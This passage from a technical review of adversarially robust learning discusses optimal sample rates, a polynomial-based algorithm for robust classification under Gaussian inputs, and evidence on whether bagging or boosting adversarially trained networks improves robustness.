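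The rate of order $v/\eta$ is optimal only in the worst case over all perturbation sets, and the true requirement for a given adversary can be much smaller. The optimal rate for particular perturbation sets is still an open question. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to a 2022 conjecture by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which proposes a dimension that would give the optimal rate for each combination of class and perturbation sets.

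### Computation and the return of Gaussian data

Both theorems treat RERM as a black box that always finds a classifier with the fewest adversarial errors. If a class has an efficient RERM and a moderate dual VC dimension, Montasser's learner is efficient too. But for many classes no efficient RERM is known, and even checking whether a classifier is robust at one input can be hard.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) address this computational problem in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, which appeared in November and assumes that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They compete with all classifiers whose decision boundary has a limited size, meaning that for every $r$, an input lies within distance $r$ of the boundary with probability at most $Kr$. $K$ is a constant for balls and at most of order $\sqrt{\log m}$ for intersections of $m$ half-spaces.

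A known method for learning such classifiers fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts according to whether the polynomial exceeds a threshold. The resulting classifier can be accurate and still have a decision boundary that passes close to far too many inputs. The natural remedy is to penalise polynomials whose value changes a lot within distance $r$ of a typical input, but computing how much the value changes is NP-hard in the worst case.

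Lange and colleagues get around this by giving the polynomial $Q(x,a)$ one extra variable, $a$, and requiring

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\|_2 \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Suppose that $x$ moves some distance in any direction while $a$ falls by the same amount. By this condition, $Q$ cannot increase along the way. Starting from $(x,r)$, it follows that $Q(x+z,0) \le Q(x,r)$ for every $z$ of length at most $r$, and in the same way $Q(x+z,0) \ge Q(x,-r)$. The difference $Q(x,r) - Q(x,-r)$ is therefore an upper limit on how much the prediction score can change under attack, and computing it takes two evaluations instead of a search over all perturbations. The condition is also convex in the coefficients of $Q$, so the fitting problem stays tractable. (The algorithm enforces the condition only on average and then smooths the polynomial.)

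The adversarial risk of the resulting classifier is at most the lowest standard risk among classifiers with boundary parameter $K$, plus a term of order $Kr$. The running time is $d$ raised to a power of order $1/r^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed radius, but at $r = 0.1$ the exponent is around 100, ignoring constants, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest. For half-spaces, an earlier algorithm by Lange and Vasilyan works for a wider family of distributions. The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary for bounding the sample size, but the fast algorithms for richer classes still need some assumption of this kind.

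### Bagging and trained networks

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether combining adversarially trained networks, as in binomial bagging, would improve accuracy under attack or reduce robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found no single remedy for robust overfitting that worked much better than early stopping. No test of the bagging idea seems to have been published yet. Related experiments offer some evidence, but it is mixed.

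Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the squared error of adversarially trained networks on unperturbed test images into two parts. Variance measures how much the predictions change when the training data change, and bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over many training sets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, bias was the larger part, and it grew steadily with the size of the training attack. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the attack size at which the network could no longer fit its training data perfectly.

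This suggests that bagging would barely improve accuracy on unperturbed images. It could lower accuracy, because each network would train on only half of the data, or 63% with bootstrap samples. Yu and colleagues found that unlabelled data and pre-trained models both reduced bias, so these look more promising than voting. But their measurements do not settle whether voting would improve accuracy under attack. In the 2019 counterexample, every classifier is right on every unperturbed input, so bias and variance on those inputs are both zero, yet voting still removes a large adversarial risk.

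Ensembles trained by boosting provide more direct evidence. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added networks one at a time, training each with extra weight on the perturbed examples that the current ensemble handled worst. They proved that some ensemble classifies every perturbed training example correctly if and only if, for every weighting of those perturbed examples, some network in the class does slightly better than chance. No single network therefore has to be correct on all perturbations of an example. On standard benchmarks, their ensembles outperformed both earlier ensembles and large single networks trained end to end.

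That last comparison matters because a vote of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as one of them, and a larger single network might use that computation better. Results of this kind also call for caution because, as Zhang and colleagues report, stronger attacks had defeated many earlier ensemble defences, including one with theoretical support that they broke.

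Other recent methods combine networks differently from bagging. *MEAT* (2024) takes a median of network weights and reports much less robust overfitting with almost no extra computation, but it produces a single network, so there is no vote. In *Learning from Peers* (2025), the networks train together on examples that fool the whole ensemble, whereas the 2026 theorems rely on training each classifier separately on its own random subsample.

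Hanneke and Shaeiri also suggest that a vote may act like a larger model, which would connect their result to the law of robustness and its claim that fitting data smoothly takes many parameters. They do not give a formal equivalence. An experiment could test the idea by comparing a vote of networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 with one network of the same total size, using attacks aimed at the vote as a whole.
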